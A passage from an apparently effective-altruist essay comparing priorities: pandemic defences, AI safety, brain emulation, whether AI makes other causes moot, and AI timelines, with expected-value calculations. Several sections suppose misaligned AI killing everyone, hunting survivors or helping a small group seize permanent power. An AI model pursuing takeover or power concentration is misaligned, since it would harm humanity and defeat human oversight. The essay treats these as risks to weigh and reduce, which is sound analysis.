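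*Early detection by sequencing* aims to find an outbreak before doctors recognise it. A laboratory takes a sample from a patient, waste water or an airport's air system, reads all the genetic material in it, and compares this with the genetic material of known organisms. A new sequence that keeps doubling from one sample to the next is a sign that something is spreading. Ord thinks China would have acted quickly in 2019 if this technology had shown that patients had a relative of the SARS virus. If infections double every four days, finding an outbreak two weeks earlier means facing about an eleventh as many cases.

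However, the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) describes how an earlier detection programme, BioWatch, which placed air monitors in American cities, raised so many false alarms over natural microbes that people stopped trusting it. Sequencing reveals much more about what is in a sample, but officials would still have to decide how much evidence justifies closing an airport.

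*Protective equipment* keeps essential workers on the job while others stay at home. A properly fitted N95 respirator filters out at least 95% of airborne test particles, whether or not they carry a known disease. Reusable rubber respirators last much longer. At an assumed $30 each, a country could buy them for 50 million workers for $1.5 billion. That is cheap for something that might keep the power, water and food supply running, but a stockpile only helps if people can get the masks quickly and will wear them.

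*Cleaning indoor air* means removing pathogens with better ventilation and filters, or killing them with ultraviolet lamps, before anyone breathes them in. Ord notes how little Covid spread on planes, which have very good filters. One type of ultraviolet light, far-UVC, seems to kill pathogens without harming skin or eyes. In a 2022 British experiment, far-UVC lamps cut airborne bacteria in a room-sized chamber by 98%.

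The evidence from ordinary buildings is weaker. An Australian trial of germicidal ultraviolet lamps in shared areas of care homes, published in 2025, found no statistically significant fall in respiratory infections in its main analysis. People may have caught infections in bedrooms, which had no lamps. Equipping most offices and schools with lamps would also cost far more than stockpiling masks, so it makes sense to run larger trials first.

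Governments have both weakened and strengthened their protections against pandemics. In August 2025, the US health department cancelled 22 projects worth nearly $500 million on mRNA vaccines, the kind that had arrived so quickly in 2020. But in July 2026, a new US policy ended federal funding for work on mirror organisms. The policy also stops federally funded scientists from turning AI designs into real pathogens, according to Wain-Hobson, who had long campaigned against such research.

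### The case for putting pandemics first

The strongest advantage of this work is that people know which changes would help. It is hard to see how a better air filter could cause a pandemic, whereas AI safety research and AI policy can both backfire. Ord points out that sequencing and clean air are effective against a wide range of pathogens, including new ones, need little public cooperation, and also help against colds and flu. He adds that research on them systematically favours defence.

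These defences also don't depend on solving an open scientific problem. Scharfman and Strahle, writing for BlueDot Impact, call the problem highly tractable and say that suitable measures already exist but teams are needed to develop and install them. BlueDot runs courses for people entering the field, so it has an interest in saying this, but the claim is plausible for masks and screening. AI safety has no comparable list of ready-made defences.

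The case for pandemic work doesn't depend on extinction, either. Superforecasters gave low estimates of the chance that a pandemic kills a tenth of humanity, 0.8% for engineered pathogens and 1% for natural ones. With eight billion people, even those estimates imply at least 14 million expected deaths by 2100, and clean air and masks would reduce both risks. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today could reasonably put this work first. In *AI could possibly end humanity but how are humans supposed to process*, AI researcher Oren Etzioni told Broad and Metz that he worried far more about an escaped virus killing millions than about an escaped AI doing so.

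### Why others still rank it lower

Most people who rank AI first do so because a pandemic is less likely to have permanent effects. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's population, but Europe recovered. A hostile AI might deliberately seek out survivors, which a virus cannot do. AI could also determine the long-run future without killing anyone, by helping a small group take power permanently. The extinction forecasts above don't include that possibility.

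Forecasters in the tournament also doubted that many people would want to use a pathogen as a weapon. Williams reports that they thought so because nobody can aim it, it is expensive and difficult to develop, and other weapons are available. Some answered that a state without nuclear weapons might want one as a deterrent, and that a few people might want to kill everyone. An accident could also cause a pandemic without anyone intending it. Even so, both experts and superforecasters thought biology was less likely to cause a catastrophe than either AI or nuclear war.

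Secrecy also makes the field harder to work in. Researchers can't openly discuss which pathogens would be worst, so newcomers find it hard to judge what matters and outsiders can't check the argument. AI safety has some of this problem, but most of its research is public.

Others expect governments to deal with bioweapons anyway, since security agencies understand them better than they understand misaligned AI. Ord found governments' record discouraging. He had expected spending to surge after Covid and later fade, but it never surged. In 2022 President Biden asked Congress for $88 billion over five years to prepare for pandemics, and Congress didn't provide it.

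### Money and people

The sizes of the two fields are hard to compare because so much ordinary health spending slightly reduces pandemic risk. Governments spend billions of dollars a year on biodefence and related work. 80,000 Hours has put the total at around $1 billion a year after discounting work that would do little against the worst pandemics. Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety grants came to $157 million in 2025, although AI companies spend more on their own.

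Counts of people have the same problem. McAleese's estimate of 1,100 full-time equivalents and the figure of a few thousand that 80,000 Hours uses cover people who chose to work on AI risk. Thousands of virologists and public health officials help prevent pandemics, but few of them think about an outbreak designed to kill as many people as possible. The office that supports the Biological Weapons Convention had about four staff for much of its history.

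Whether AI or engineered pandemics ranks higher can depend on how much health spending is counted as work on engineered pandemics. Suppose AI safety gets $500 million a year in total (an invented figure), AI is three times as large a risk as engineered pandemics, and doubling the money spent on either problem would solve the same share of it.

| Yearly spending on pandemics that counts | Better use of the next dollar now | If AI safety funding triples |
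|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | AI, by a factor of 6 | AI, by a factor of 2 |
| $100 million | Pandemics, by a factor of 1.7 | Pandemics, by a factor of 5 |

With the superforecasters' ratio of 38 instead of 3, AI would be the better priority in every case. So a longtermist who shares their view of extinction risk should probably stay with AI, even after the new money arrives. Someone who agrees with Ord about the ratio and thinks most health spending would do little against an engineered pathogen has a good reason to give to biosecurity now.

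A person's skills could easily matter more to their choice of career than any of these factors. Biologists, ventilation engineers and people who can run a factory are more useful in work on pandemics than in most AI safety jobs. Garfinkel's advice not to push someone drawn to biology into AI still looks right. A machine learning researcher who switched to work on pandemics would usually lose most of their advantage, unless they worked on keeping AI models from helping with bioweapons.

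### Whether high risk makes either cause less valuable

People who worry about both AI and pandemics often take a high total risk as a reason to work on reducing it. Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that it can be the opposite. He uses a simple model, adapted from Ord, in which every century of human existence has the same value *v*, every century carries the same risk *r* of extinction, and an action now changes only this century's risk. The expected value of the future is then

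V = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries like this one. At 0.1% it is worth 999.

Now suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*:

1. The chance of surviving the century rises by *fr*.
2. Surviving is worth *v* for this century plus *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* for the ones after it, which adds up to *v*/*r*.
3. The gain is therefore *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

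Halving the risk for a century is worth half a century of human existence, whether the risk starts at 20% or 2%. Removing it entirely for a century is never worth more than one century, because the same dangers return in the next.

Reducing risk by a fixed amount is worth less when the total risk is higher. Suppose the risk per century is 10% from AI and 3% from pandemics, and nothing else threatens humanity. Eliminating this century's pandemic risk would be worth 3/13, or about 0.23, of a century. Without the AI risk, the same work would be worth a whole century, because the people it saved would have a much longer future.

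The argument reduces the value of each percentage point of risk reduction equally for AI and pandemics, so it doesn't favour either over the other. It does weaken the longtermist case for prioritising either over causes such as global poverty. But a century of human life is still enormously valuable, and the argument doesn't affect the case based on people alive today.

The main reply is that the risk may be high only for a limited time, which Thorstad calls the time of perils. If humanity gets through a dangerous period and is then fairly safe, surviving this century opens up a very long future. He calculates the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, when the risk is 20% per century during the dangerous period:

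| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | Danger lasts 10 centuries | Danger lasts 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 16*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.01% | 160*v* | 26.9*v* | 0.1*v* |

In the constant-risk model the same action is worth 0.1*v*, so the reply works only if the period of danger is short and the risk afterwards is very low. Thorstad doubts that anyone has shown this. Ord hopes humanity will become wiser, but gives few details of how greater wisdom would make humanity safe. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that richer societies will spend more on safety, because they have more to lose and gain less from extra consumption. Thorstad replies that the worst risks come more from new technology than from consumption, and that countries tend to leave one another to pay for global safety.

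Pandemic defences offer a more specific way for risk to fall, since good ventilation could protect people for centuries if they maintained it. But in the example above, removing pandemic risk from every century would still leave the 10% risk from AI. By Thorstad's formula, that would be worth about 2.3 centuries, while permanently removing the AI risk instead would be worth about 26. The AI risk is a little over three times as large, but removing it is worth eleven times as much because the largest remaining risk limits how long humanity can expect to last.

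There is also some reason to expect the danger from AI to be temporary. If people learn to build very capable AI safely and share the method, later systems may be much less dangerous, and they could help to prevent pandemics too. Thorstad explicitly leaves aside the possibility that AI will end the time of perils. Knowledge of how to misuse biology won't disappear, so each generation would have to keep its defences working. This is a good longtermist argument for AI safety over biosecurity, but it depends on somebody finding a lasting way to make AI safe, while buying masks requires no comparable discovery.

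## Brain emulation and the order in which technologies arrive

Some technologies matter largely because of their effects on other technologies. Safe and very capable AI, for example, might help people prevent pandemics, whereas a stockpile of masks wouldn't reduce the risks from AI. This gives longtermists another possible way to have influence, because people who can't stop a technology from arriving might still affect what arrives before it.

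Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, called this differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from the dangerous ones. He favoured it because he thought bans probably couldn't stop a profitable technology everywhere, at least if making it doesn't require rare materials or large factories. An imperfect ban is good enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but not for a self-replicating machine that could destroy the biosphere after one release. In biology, he wanted vaccines, sensors and protective gear to advance ahead of weapons, and much of today's work on pandemic defences follows that advice.

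He may have been too pessimistic about bans, because law and public opinion partly determine what is profitable. Many countries prohibit human reproductive cloning, and no clinic is known to offer it, though some people would presumably pay for it.

It can also be hard to tell which technologies are protective. Bostrom wanted to promote surveillance because it would make rules easier to enforce, but someone who fears a permanent dictatorship would want to slow it down. *Differential technological development*, a grantmaker's early thoughts on which sciences to speed up, warned that advances in fields from neuroscience to robotics could affect the long-term future for better or worse.

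### Superintelligence before nanotechnology

Bostrom applied the idea to superintelligence and molecular nanotechnology, and concluded that superintelligence should come first:

1. If superintelligence is possible, somebody will probably build it eventually, so humanity will have to face its risks in any case.
2. A superintelligence that turned out well could reduce the risks from nanotechnology. It could advise governments, and it could shorten the dangerous period between the first destructive machines and the defences against them.
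3. Nanotechnology would do little to reduce the risks from superintelligence.
4. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity therefore has to survive both risks in full. If superintelligence comes first and goes well, most of the nanotechnology risk may disappear.

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Bostrom concluded that the overall risk would be lowest if people built superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

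Suppose that superintelligence carries a 10% risk of existential catastrophe, and that nanotechnology carries a 5% risk without a superintelligence's help and a 0.5% risk with it. The chance of surviving both is 0.9 × 0.95, or 85.5%, if nanotechnology comes first, and 0.9 × 0.995, or about 89.6%, if superintelligence comes first. Developing superintelligence first therefore raises the chance of survival by about four percentage points.

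But building something carefully usually takes longer. In this example, if haste raised the risk from superintelligence from 10% to just over 14%, the advantage of AI coming first would be gone. Speeding up AI also helps only if nanotechnology would otherwise have come first, and Snodin put the chance of that happening by 2040 at 1–2%. At 1.5%, the expected gain from ensuring that AI comes first falls to about 0.06 percentage points, so hurrying AI would be a mistake if it raised the risk from AI by more than that. The risk figures are invented, but the argument for speeding up AI was much stronger in 2003, when it was less clear which technology would come first.

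### The cost of waiting

People face other dangers besides nanotechnology while they wait for superintelligence. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguished between state risks and step risks. As EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* explains, a state risk comes from being in a particular situation and adds up over time. For example, an asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk comes from moving to a new situation. The danger from building the first superintelligence is mostly a step risk. Waiting doesn't by itself increase it, and people may be able to reduce it if they use the time well.

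A delay therefore makes sense if it reduces the step risk by more than the state risk that builds up in the meantime. Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics over a century comes to about 0.03 percentage points a year. Even if all the dangers besides AI totalled five times that, a year's delay would only have to cut the risk from AI by about 0.17 points. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* makes the same comparison.

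Bostrom first favoured speed and later opposed it, applying the same principle both times. *Superintelligence 27*, Katja Grace's notes for a reading group on his book, summarises his later view that faster progress in computer hardware is probably bad, partly because it would bring machine intelligence sooner and let people build it with less understanding. By then he thought the state risks of waiting were low compared with the step risk from AI. He allowed that people who care only about those now alive have a reason to want speed, since many people alive today will die waiting for technology that might have saved them.

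Grace also reports an objection from Kenzi Amodei. Astronomers see no sign of civilisations spreading through space, so some step between a lifeless planet and such a civilisation must be extremely hard. If that step is still ahead of us, it probably isn't a takeover by the kind of AI Bostrom describes, because that AI would spread visibly too. Other dangers, especially ones that come before AI, would then be worse than they look, and waiting would be more dangerous. But the hard step may just as well be the origin of life, in which case the absence of visible civilisations gives us no reason to hurry.

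### Who controls the order

Bostrom wrote that how much "we" can affect the order in which technologies arrive depends on who "we" are. Companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI. A donor who wanted AI to arrive before nanotechnology didn't need to do anything, and one who wanted nanotechnology first could have done very little.

Technologies also speed one another up. AI has already revived the protein route to nanotechnology, and advanced nanotechnology could produce better computers and so bring AI sooner. Someone who advances one of them may therefore also advance the other.

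People have more control over a technology when it depends on a few funders and isn't worth much money, as mirror life shows. Brain emulation is in a similar position. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on it, so a single donor could substantially change how fast it develops. But if the donor wants emulation to arrive before advanced AI, success also depends on how fast the AI industry moves.

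### How to emulate a brain

Zanichelli and colleagues call a model an emulation only if it behaves as the brain does for the same internal reasons. In their example, a language model trained on someone's diary could imitate the person's style, but if you asked it about a childhood memory that wasn't in the diary, it would probably make something up. An emulation would find the memory or report that it wasn't there.

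The standard plan comes from Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, which grew out of an Oxford workshop in 2007. It has three requirements:

1. *Scanning.* Researchers preserve a dead brain with chemicals, cut it into extremely thin slices, photograph them under a microscope and trace which neurons connect to which. This destroys the brain.
2. *Modelling.* They work out the rules by which each neuron responds to its inputs, and by which its connections change as the animal learns. For this they also need recordings from living brains.
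3. *Computing.* They run all the neurons together, fast enough to be useful, and connect them to a real or simulated body.

Modelling may turn out to be the hardest part of brain emulation. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 essay, points out that scientists understand quite well how a neuron responds over milliseconds, but not how its connections change over hours and days. Most existing models leave those changes out, so they can't learn. Small errors could matter a great deal, since common antidepressants and sedatives change people's emotions and memory by altering a few molecules. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might be recognisably the same person but act as if drunk or insane.

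### Why emulation might be safer, or might not

In 2002, Bostrom made an exception to his preferred order of technologies. He wrote that if it was important to reach superintelligence by uploading human minds instead of designing artificial ones, it might be useful for nanotechnology to come first, because it would make uploading much easier. His 2014 book, as Grace summarises it, considers three reasons why emulations might be safer than other AI.

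One argument for developing brain emulation before AI is that people have long experience of how human minds behave. But they have no experience of a mind copied a thousand times or modified to think faster. Engineers could also design an AI to be easy to understand.

Emulations would also start out with human values. This is the most attractive of the three reasons, because nobody knows how to write those values down for a machine. However, an emulation might be accurate enough to do useful work before it was accurate enough to preserve someone's kindness. Many people would also behave badly with that much power.

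The remaining hope is that progress would be slower, and so easier to control, because the first emulations would be no cleverer than the people they were copied from. Grace doubted this because emulation might be especially prone to sudden progress. Her point is plausible, since a scan that got most of the brain's connections right might produce nothing useful until researchers fixed the last serious error.

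Even if emulation were safe, somebody would probably still build artificial superintelligence later, so humanity would face two transitions instead of one. Emulated researchers could make the second transition safer, because they would be faster and more numerous than biological ones. Bostrom thought emulation probably reduced the danger of the first transition, but he couldn't tell whether it reduced the total danger.

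He also worried that scientists trying to copy a brain might learn just enough about how it works for someone to build a brain-like AI with neither human values nor a careful design. A programme meant to produce a safer kind of mind would then have brought forward a more dangerous one. This was a serious objection in 2014. It matters less now that AI companies have made so much progress without copying the brain in detail, but that progress also leaves less time for emulation to come first.

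### From flies to mice

The table combines figures from Zanichelli and colleagues with the forecasts of one of them, Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026).

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Most neurons recorded at once | First convincing emulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | About 300 | Complete | About half | No separate forecast |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | Complete | Tens of thousands | In 3–8 years, about $100 million |
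| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | About 1 million | 2030s, about $1 billion |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, mostly unchecked | Tiny areas, in patients | Late 2040s, tens of billions of dollars |

Schons calls these forecasts optimistic. He says costs could easily be ten times higher and a human emulation could take another 20 to 50 years. The first human emulation would be generic, built from many people's data, and would not preserve anyone's memories or personality.

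Wiring maps have improved fastest. Mapping a neuron cost about $16,500 in the first worm project, which finished in 1986, and costs about $100 in recent work on small animals. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that a complete mouse map could take 17 years and require $7–21 billion for human proofreading alone. Schons now thinks it could take about five years and cost between $100 million and a few hundred million dollars. Researchers can swell brain tissue until the connections are visible under ordinary microscopes, and an AI tool from Google has cut the proofreading about 80-fold. A map of a human brain would still cost around $100 billion at current prices.

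Emulating a brain takes more than a complete wiring map. In 2024 scientists at Berkeley used the fly's wiring to build a model that responded to sugar much as a real fly's brain does, but they silenced most of the virtual brain to keep it from interfering. In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems connected a model of this kind to a simulated body and produced several behaviours. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that the company plans to emulate a mouse within two years. That looks very unlikely, because nobody has a complete mouse wiring map and a large American government project aims only to have the infrastructure for one by 2033.

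Lifelike behaviour is also weak evidence that a brain model is right. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) connected a worm's wiring map to a simulated fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate between them. The simulated fly walked very realistically, even though worms have no legs. The added network can evidently produce most of the realistic behaviour, whatever brain is attached to it.

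A month later, people were using a newly released map of a male fly's nervous system to make virtual flies play video games, and posting videos of the results. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, looked at how the demonstrations worked and concluded that nobody has uploaded a fly. The fly that played Beat Saber had learned only one song and made little use of what it could see.

### Whether emulation can still arrive in time

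If AI development continues at roughly its present pace, human brain emulation will almost certainly come too late to help make the first advanced AI safe, even if it arrives by the late 2040s. The AI Futures Project expects companies to be able to automate AI research in 2027, and even its plan for a long pause would delay superintelligence only until 2040.

AI could speed up emulation too. The 2026 essay assumes that AI with the full range of human abilities could do all the thinking, and estimates how long the physical work would take. Neurons grown for experiments need one to three months to mature. Researchers would then have to test the method on at least one mouse before using it on a human brain, which it would destroy. The physical work would take about six months if everything worked the first time, but more likely over a year.

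Each emulation would then need about 20,000 H100s (a chip widely used for AI), costing about $40,000 an hour. It would think at most about five times as fast as a person, so the equivalent of an hour of human thought would cost $8,000 to $40,000, while a senior professional charges about $200. The same chips could run more than a thousand copies of a leading AI model. So emulations would be worth having only if people needed human minds in particular, and only if they had stopped improving other AI while waiting for emulations.

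The essay estimates what a $100 million donation now would achieve in that scenario. It would speed up emulation by perhaps Δ = 0.3 months out of a total of T = 12. If a pause on AI has the same chance *h* of collapsing each month, the probability that it collapses during the time saved is roughly

*h*Δ × e<sup>−*hT*</sup>

This is highest when *h* = 1/*T*, where it comes to about 0.9%. The essay uses 0.3%, because the timing is unlikely to be ideal. It then assumes a 10% chance that emulations are useful, a 10% chance that the world agrees to pause, and a ten-point cut in existential risk if both are true and the emulations arrive in time:

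0.3% × 10% × 10% × 10 percentage points = 0.0003 percentage points

If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, this would save about 24,000 lives in expectation, at roughly $4,200 each. That would be good value by most standards, but according to the essay it is probably less cost-effective than other work on existential risk.

But the essay also estimates that the same $100 million would bring advanced AI forward by about a day, which it treats as too small to matter. The benefit of faster emulation is so small, though, that losing a day of preparation would outweigh it if an extra year would reduce the risk from AI by more than about 0.11 percentage points. Most people who want to slow AI down think a year is worth far more than that. Bostrom's worry about partial results could therefore still be decisive, even though neuroscience now contributes so little to AI.

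All these inputs are guesses. A long, stable pause would make emulation look much better, because researchers would have time to find out whether a copied mind stays sane. Emulating a fly is also worthwhile for reasons unrelated to AI, such as testing theories of how brains work. Schons began researching the subject mainly because he hoped it would make AI safer. He is now less sure that it will, because AI is developing so quickly, and is more hopeful about its value to neuroscience and medicine.

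## Does a coming AI transition make other work pointless?

AI might overtake other projects besides brain emulation. Some effective altruists suspect that AI will soon change the world so much that today's work on malaria, animal welfare and many other problems won't matter. If so, AI safety and governance work is the best priority by default, and nobody needs to compare its marginal value with that of distributing mosquito nets.

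People argue for this in three ways:

- Aligned AI, meaning AI that does what people intend, will solve the other problems better and faster than humans could.
- Misaligned AI will kill everyone or permanently take control, which would make the other problems moot.
- AI will change technology, politics and the economy so unpredictably that today's plans will be obsolete, so it is better to save resources and wait.

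These arguments rest on very different predictions, but they have the same structure:

1. The value of the future passes through the AI transition, and other work has no significant effect that AI won't cancel or replace.
2. The only useful thing to do now is therefore to help the transition go well.
3. Only direct work on AI can do that.

If all this is true, only direct work on AI is useful.

### Doubts about each step

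The first step treats the transition almost as a single event. That may be right if AI research becomes automated and capabilities then grow explosively. But AI could also spread through farms, hospitals and governments at different speeds over decades, which would leave plenty of time for other work to matter. In 1951 Bertrand Russell predicted that by the end of the century, unless something unforeseeable happened, humanity would have died out, fallen back into barbarism or come under a single world government. None of this happened, and diplomacy and conventional armies stayed important after nuclear weapons were invented. But one failed prediction is only weak evidence about AI, which could affect many more parts of life than nuclear weapons.

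The second step is doubtful even if the first is right. A child who avoids malaria in 2027 benefits whatever happens in 2040, so calling that benefit negligible requires either a strong form of longtermism or a transition that is almost here. The threat of extinction doesn't much change this unless extinction is very likely. A nuclear war would also make most other work moot, but few people conclude that everyone should work on preventing one. If the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10%, other work still matters in the other 90% of cases.

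The third step is wrong if other work affects how the transition goes. For example, if AI locks in whatever values people hold when it arrives, campaigns that change those values beforehand would be among the most important work on AI, even if the campaigners never mention AI. Vinding's case for working on institutions and general values is similar. However, it is convenient for people to believe that their existing project is the best preparation for AI, so anyone who claims this needs to explain how their work would help.

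The arguments can also count against AI work itself. If aligned AI will solve everything, it may solve the later problems of AI safety too. And if the world after AI is too unpredictable to plan for, it is hard to explain how an AI policy paper written this year will improve that world.

Delaying donations makes more sense than pausing work. A donor can invest for five years and then give, but a charity that stops work for five years will lose most of its experienced staff. Some knowledge will also remain useful after the transition, such as which animals can suffer and what harms them.

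### Factory farming and malaria nets

AI could end factory farming by inventing a much cheaper way to grow meat from animal cells. The objection that it would take years to build enough factories is weak, because AI might go straight to an efficient process, and investors who had grown rich from AI could pay for many factories at once.

Law and culture are harder to change. Italy banned cultivated meat in 2023 and Florida banned its sale in 2024, long before it was cheap enough to compete with ordinary meat. Many people don't want to eat cultivated meat, and meat companies can use AI too, to lobby governments and make factory farms more profitable. An aligned AI wouldn't necessarily object, since most of the people giving it instructions would be people who buy factory-farmed meat. Nobody knows whether a large enough price difference would change the culture quickly.

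AI therefore affects some kinds of animal advocacy differently from others. Human research on cultivated meat may lose much of its value if AI will soon do it better. A campaign to ban a cruel new farming method may gain value if AI would otherwise help the method spread.

Malaria looks easier for AI to solve, because no industry defends it and better drugs or vaccines would help a lot. But a good treatment can fail to reach people. By one estimate, cuts to American foreign aid could lead to 14 million deaths by 2030, many of them from diseases that doctors already know how to treat or prevent.

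Mosquito nets also provide their benefits quickly, since they last only about three years. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI makes them unnecessary halfway through that time. They would then lose a quarter of their expected value, whereas a research project that needed ten years to produce any benefit would lose half.

This leaves out what happens to the people the nets save. Most of the value of saving a child comes from the decades of life that follow, and an AI catastrophe in 2030 would cut those decades short. With a 10% chance of such a catastrophe, the nets lose a little under a tenth of their value. But a good outcome from AI would make the nets more valuable, because a child who survives until AI has transformed medicine might live a longer and healthier life than anyone has before.

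### Undercutting and outweighing

Someone can accept all this and still put AI first, because other work can be useful and yet be a worse choice. AI *undercuts* a project if it reduces the good that the project would do. AI work *outweighs* a project if the project would still do as much good, but AI work would do more. People who defend malaria nets or animal campaigns against the three arguments are mostly answering the claim that AI undercuts those projects. A malaria researcher may be right that her work is still useful, but she also needs to ask whether she could do much more good elsewhere.

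In a milder version of the undercutting argument, AI removes perhaps 50–90% of the value of other work. That could justify moving a lot of money without making the other work pointless. But the discount varies by project, and AI makes some projects more valuable, such as screening DNA orders. People who put AI first reply that such cases are unusual, and that a project chosen without AI in mind will rarely look better once AI is taken into account. That seems a sensible default, though pandemic prevention is a large exception.

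To show that AI work outweighs other work, we have to compare what the next dollar would do in each. If malaria nets save a life for every $5,000, which is close to common estimates, $100 million saves 20,000 lives. With eight billion people alive, the same money spent on AI safety would have to reduce the chance of near-term extinction by 0.00025 percentage points to save as many lives in expectation.

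Now suppose that AI has a 5% chance of killing everyone soon, that AI safety gets $500 million a year, and that doubling this would remove a tenth of the risk. With logarithmic returns, an extra $100 million would reduce the risk by

5% × 10% × log₂(600/500) ≈ 0.13 percentage points

The figures for AI are invented, but they would have to be about 500 times too optimistic before nets came out ahead. The argument is much more vulnerable to mistakes about whether the spending lowers or raises the risk. If each year of preparation cuts the risk by two percentage points, spending that brought dangerous AI forward by 24 days would cancel the whole benefit.

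Comparisons with animal causes also depend on values. Forbes' *AI boom je stvorio novu generaciju mladih filantropa* describes a fundraising appeal by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who told listeners that a dollar could get ten hens out of cages and prevent ten years of suffering. At that rate, $100 million would prevent a billion years of suffering. Whether this is better than a 0.13-point reduction in extinction risk depends on how much a year of a hen's life matters.

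Estimates of extinction risk are even less useful to people who mainly want to reduce suffering. The case for working on AI in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Should Suffering-Reducers Focus on AI?* is that AI could entrench harmful values, expand factory farming or create artificial minds that suffer. But advances in alignment could make AI easier to misuse. The organisation suggests giving AI attention without letting it dominate, and favours neglected subjects such as suffering in artificial minds.

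### Which arrival date to plan for

People who have chosen to work on AI still have to decide when they expect the AI transition to happen. Two researchers estimated how good the future would be if companies fully automated AI research in 2027, 2035 or 2045, assuming that AI doesn't take over. Their estimates matter because preventing a takeover does more good if civilisation flourishes afterwards.

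They each estimated the chance of getting past four obstacles in the following century. The table gives the first researcher's figure and then the second's.

| Condition | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tiny group seizes extreme power | 76%, 80% | 80%, 87% | 75%, 80% |
| No other catastrophe, such as a war or pandemic | 97%, 99% | 96%, 97% | 95%, 96% |
| People with good enough values have power | 57%, 16% | 65%, 20% | 55%, 14% |
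| They don't go wrong when reflecting on those values or combining them | 50%, 35% | 55%, 42% | 40%, 40% |
| All four | 21%, 4.4% | 27%, 6.8% | 16%, 4.2% |

The bottom row multiplies the researchers' unrounded inputs. Their own total for the first researcher in 2045 was 14%, apparently because of a small error.

Both researchers think 2035 would be the best date for an explosion in AI capabilities. An explosion in 2027 would give institutions little time to react, and a small group might use it to seize power. By 2045, authoritarian governments, especially China's, might have much more influence over AI. The researchers disagree far more about people's values than about dates, and they call the exercise very rough. But they agree fairly closely that a future saved in 2035 would be worth 1.3 to 1.5 times as much as one saved in 2027.

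A researcher who could reduce the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore have to reduce it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario to do as much good. The two authors think experienced safety researchers and policy experts can probably do this, because few other people will be ready if AI comes early and many of these experts already work with the leading companies. These experts should therefore plan for early dates.

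Funders are in a different position, because it is hard to spend billions of dollars well in a few months. With more time, they can start organisations and train people, and may eventually pay for large numbers of trustworthy AI researchers. Effective altruism has historically grown by 10–25% a year, and another eight years at that rate would increase its resources two- to sixfold. The authors therefore advise funders to plan for dates closer to 2035. They tentatively suggest 2045 for people trying to improve futures in which AI doesn't take over, because they think a takeover is less likely if AI comes later.

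These estimates deliberately leave out how likely each date is. If a grant would do twice as much good in the 2035 scenario but the 2027 scenario is three times as likely, the funder should still plan for 2027.

In his March 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues against settling on one date because experts disagree too much and many are very uncertain themselves. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for short timelines, thought 2028 was the most likely single year for AI to match top human experts at almost all intellectual work, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would happen by then and a 10% chance that it would take until after 2050. Ord's own median for transformative AI was 2038, and his 80% interval ran from 3 to 100 years away.

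Ord wants governments to do more to prepare for AI arriving soon. But he suspects that people already working on AI risk neglect projects that need five years or more, such as founding a research field or writing a book. A book takes about five years to have much effect, and in March he put the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5. At those odds, a new book would keep about 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. If someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, Ord guesses it will still be their best about half the time after they account for AI timelines.

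One reply to *Broad Timelines* argues that most people should plan for short timelines anyway. Its reasons are that it is easier to plan for a world like today's, the danger is probably greater if AI comes soon, and work done for early dates is usually still useful later, while work done for later dates is less often useful if AI comes early. Another reply argues that the field is probably not hedging properly even against early AI, because it puts too little effort into slowing AI down.

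Events in 2026 have strengthened the case for early dates, especially the AI Futures Project's forecast of automated AI research in 2027 and METR's findings about Anthropic. Ord was forecasting something more demanding, AI that could take over the world and that doubles the pace of science and technology generally. But automated AI research could lead there quickly, so his 1 in 5 chance now looks low. If the chance were 1 in 2, a book that needed five years would keep only half its value.

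Later dates still deserve some attention. Governments might agree to a long pause, and then somebody would need to know how to use the extra time. Wiblin (2026), in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, quotes a Cold War example in which the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to prove that they were destroying bombers. Eventually somebody suggested sawing the planes in half where the other side's spy planes could see them. Ord thinks people have ideas like this only after working on a problem for a long time. An AI treaty may need equally inventive ways to check compliance.

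Most newcomers also don't have time to prepare for an AI transition in 2027, however likely one is, so someone starting a degree this winter should choose skills that would be useful if the transition came later.

Coefficient Giving is trying to plan for both short and long AI timelines. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote in March that people with short timelines had predicted recent progress much better than he had. The organisation had already started a team to prepare for AI arriving soon. But if it had to choose, it would accept slower growth in its AI grants in 2026 to build organisations that could use much more money in 2027 and 2028. It would be betting that those organisations will have enough time to make a difference.

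### How priorities have changed

Effective altruists have been moving towards AI for years, but they haven't given up on other causes. Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series Cause Prioritization* found that 42% of them had changed their main cause since joining. Of those, 57% had moved away from global poverty and 54% towards the long-term future and catastrophic risks.

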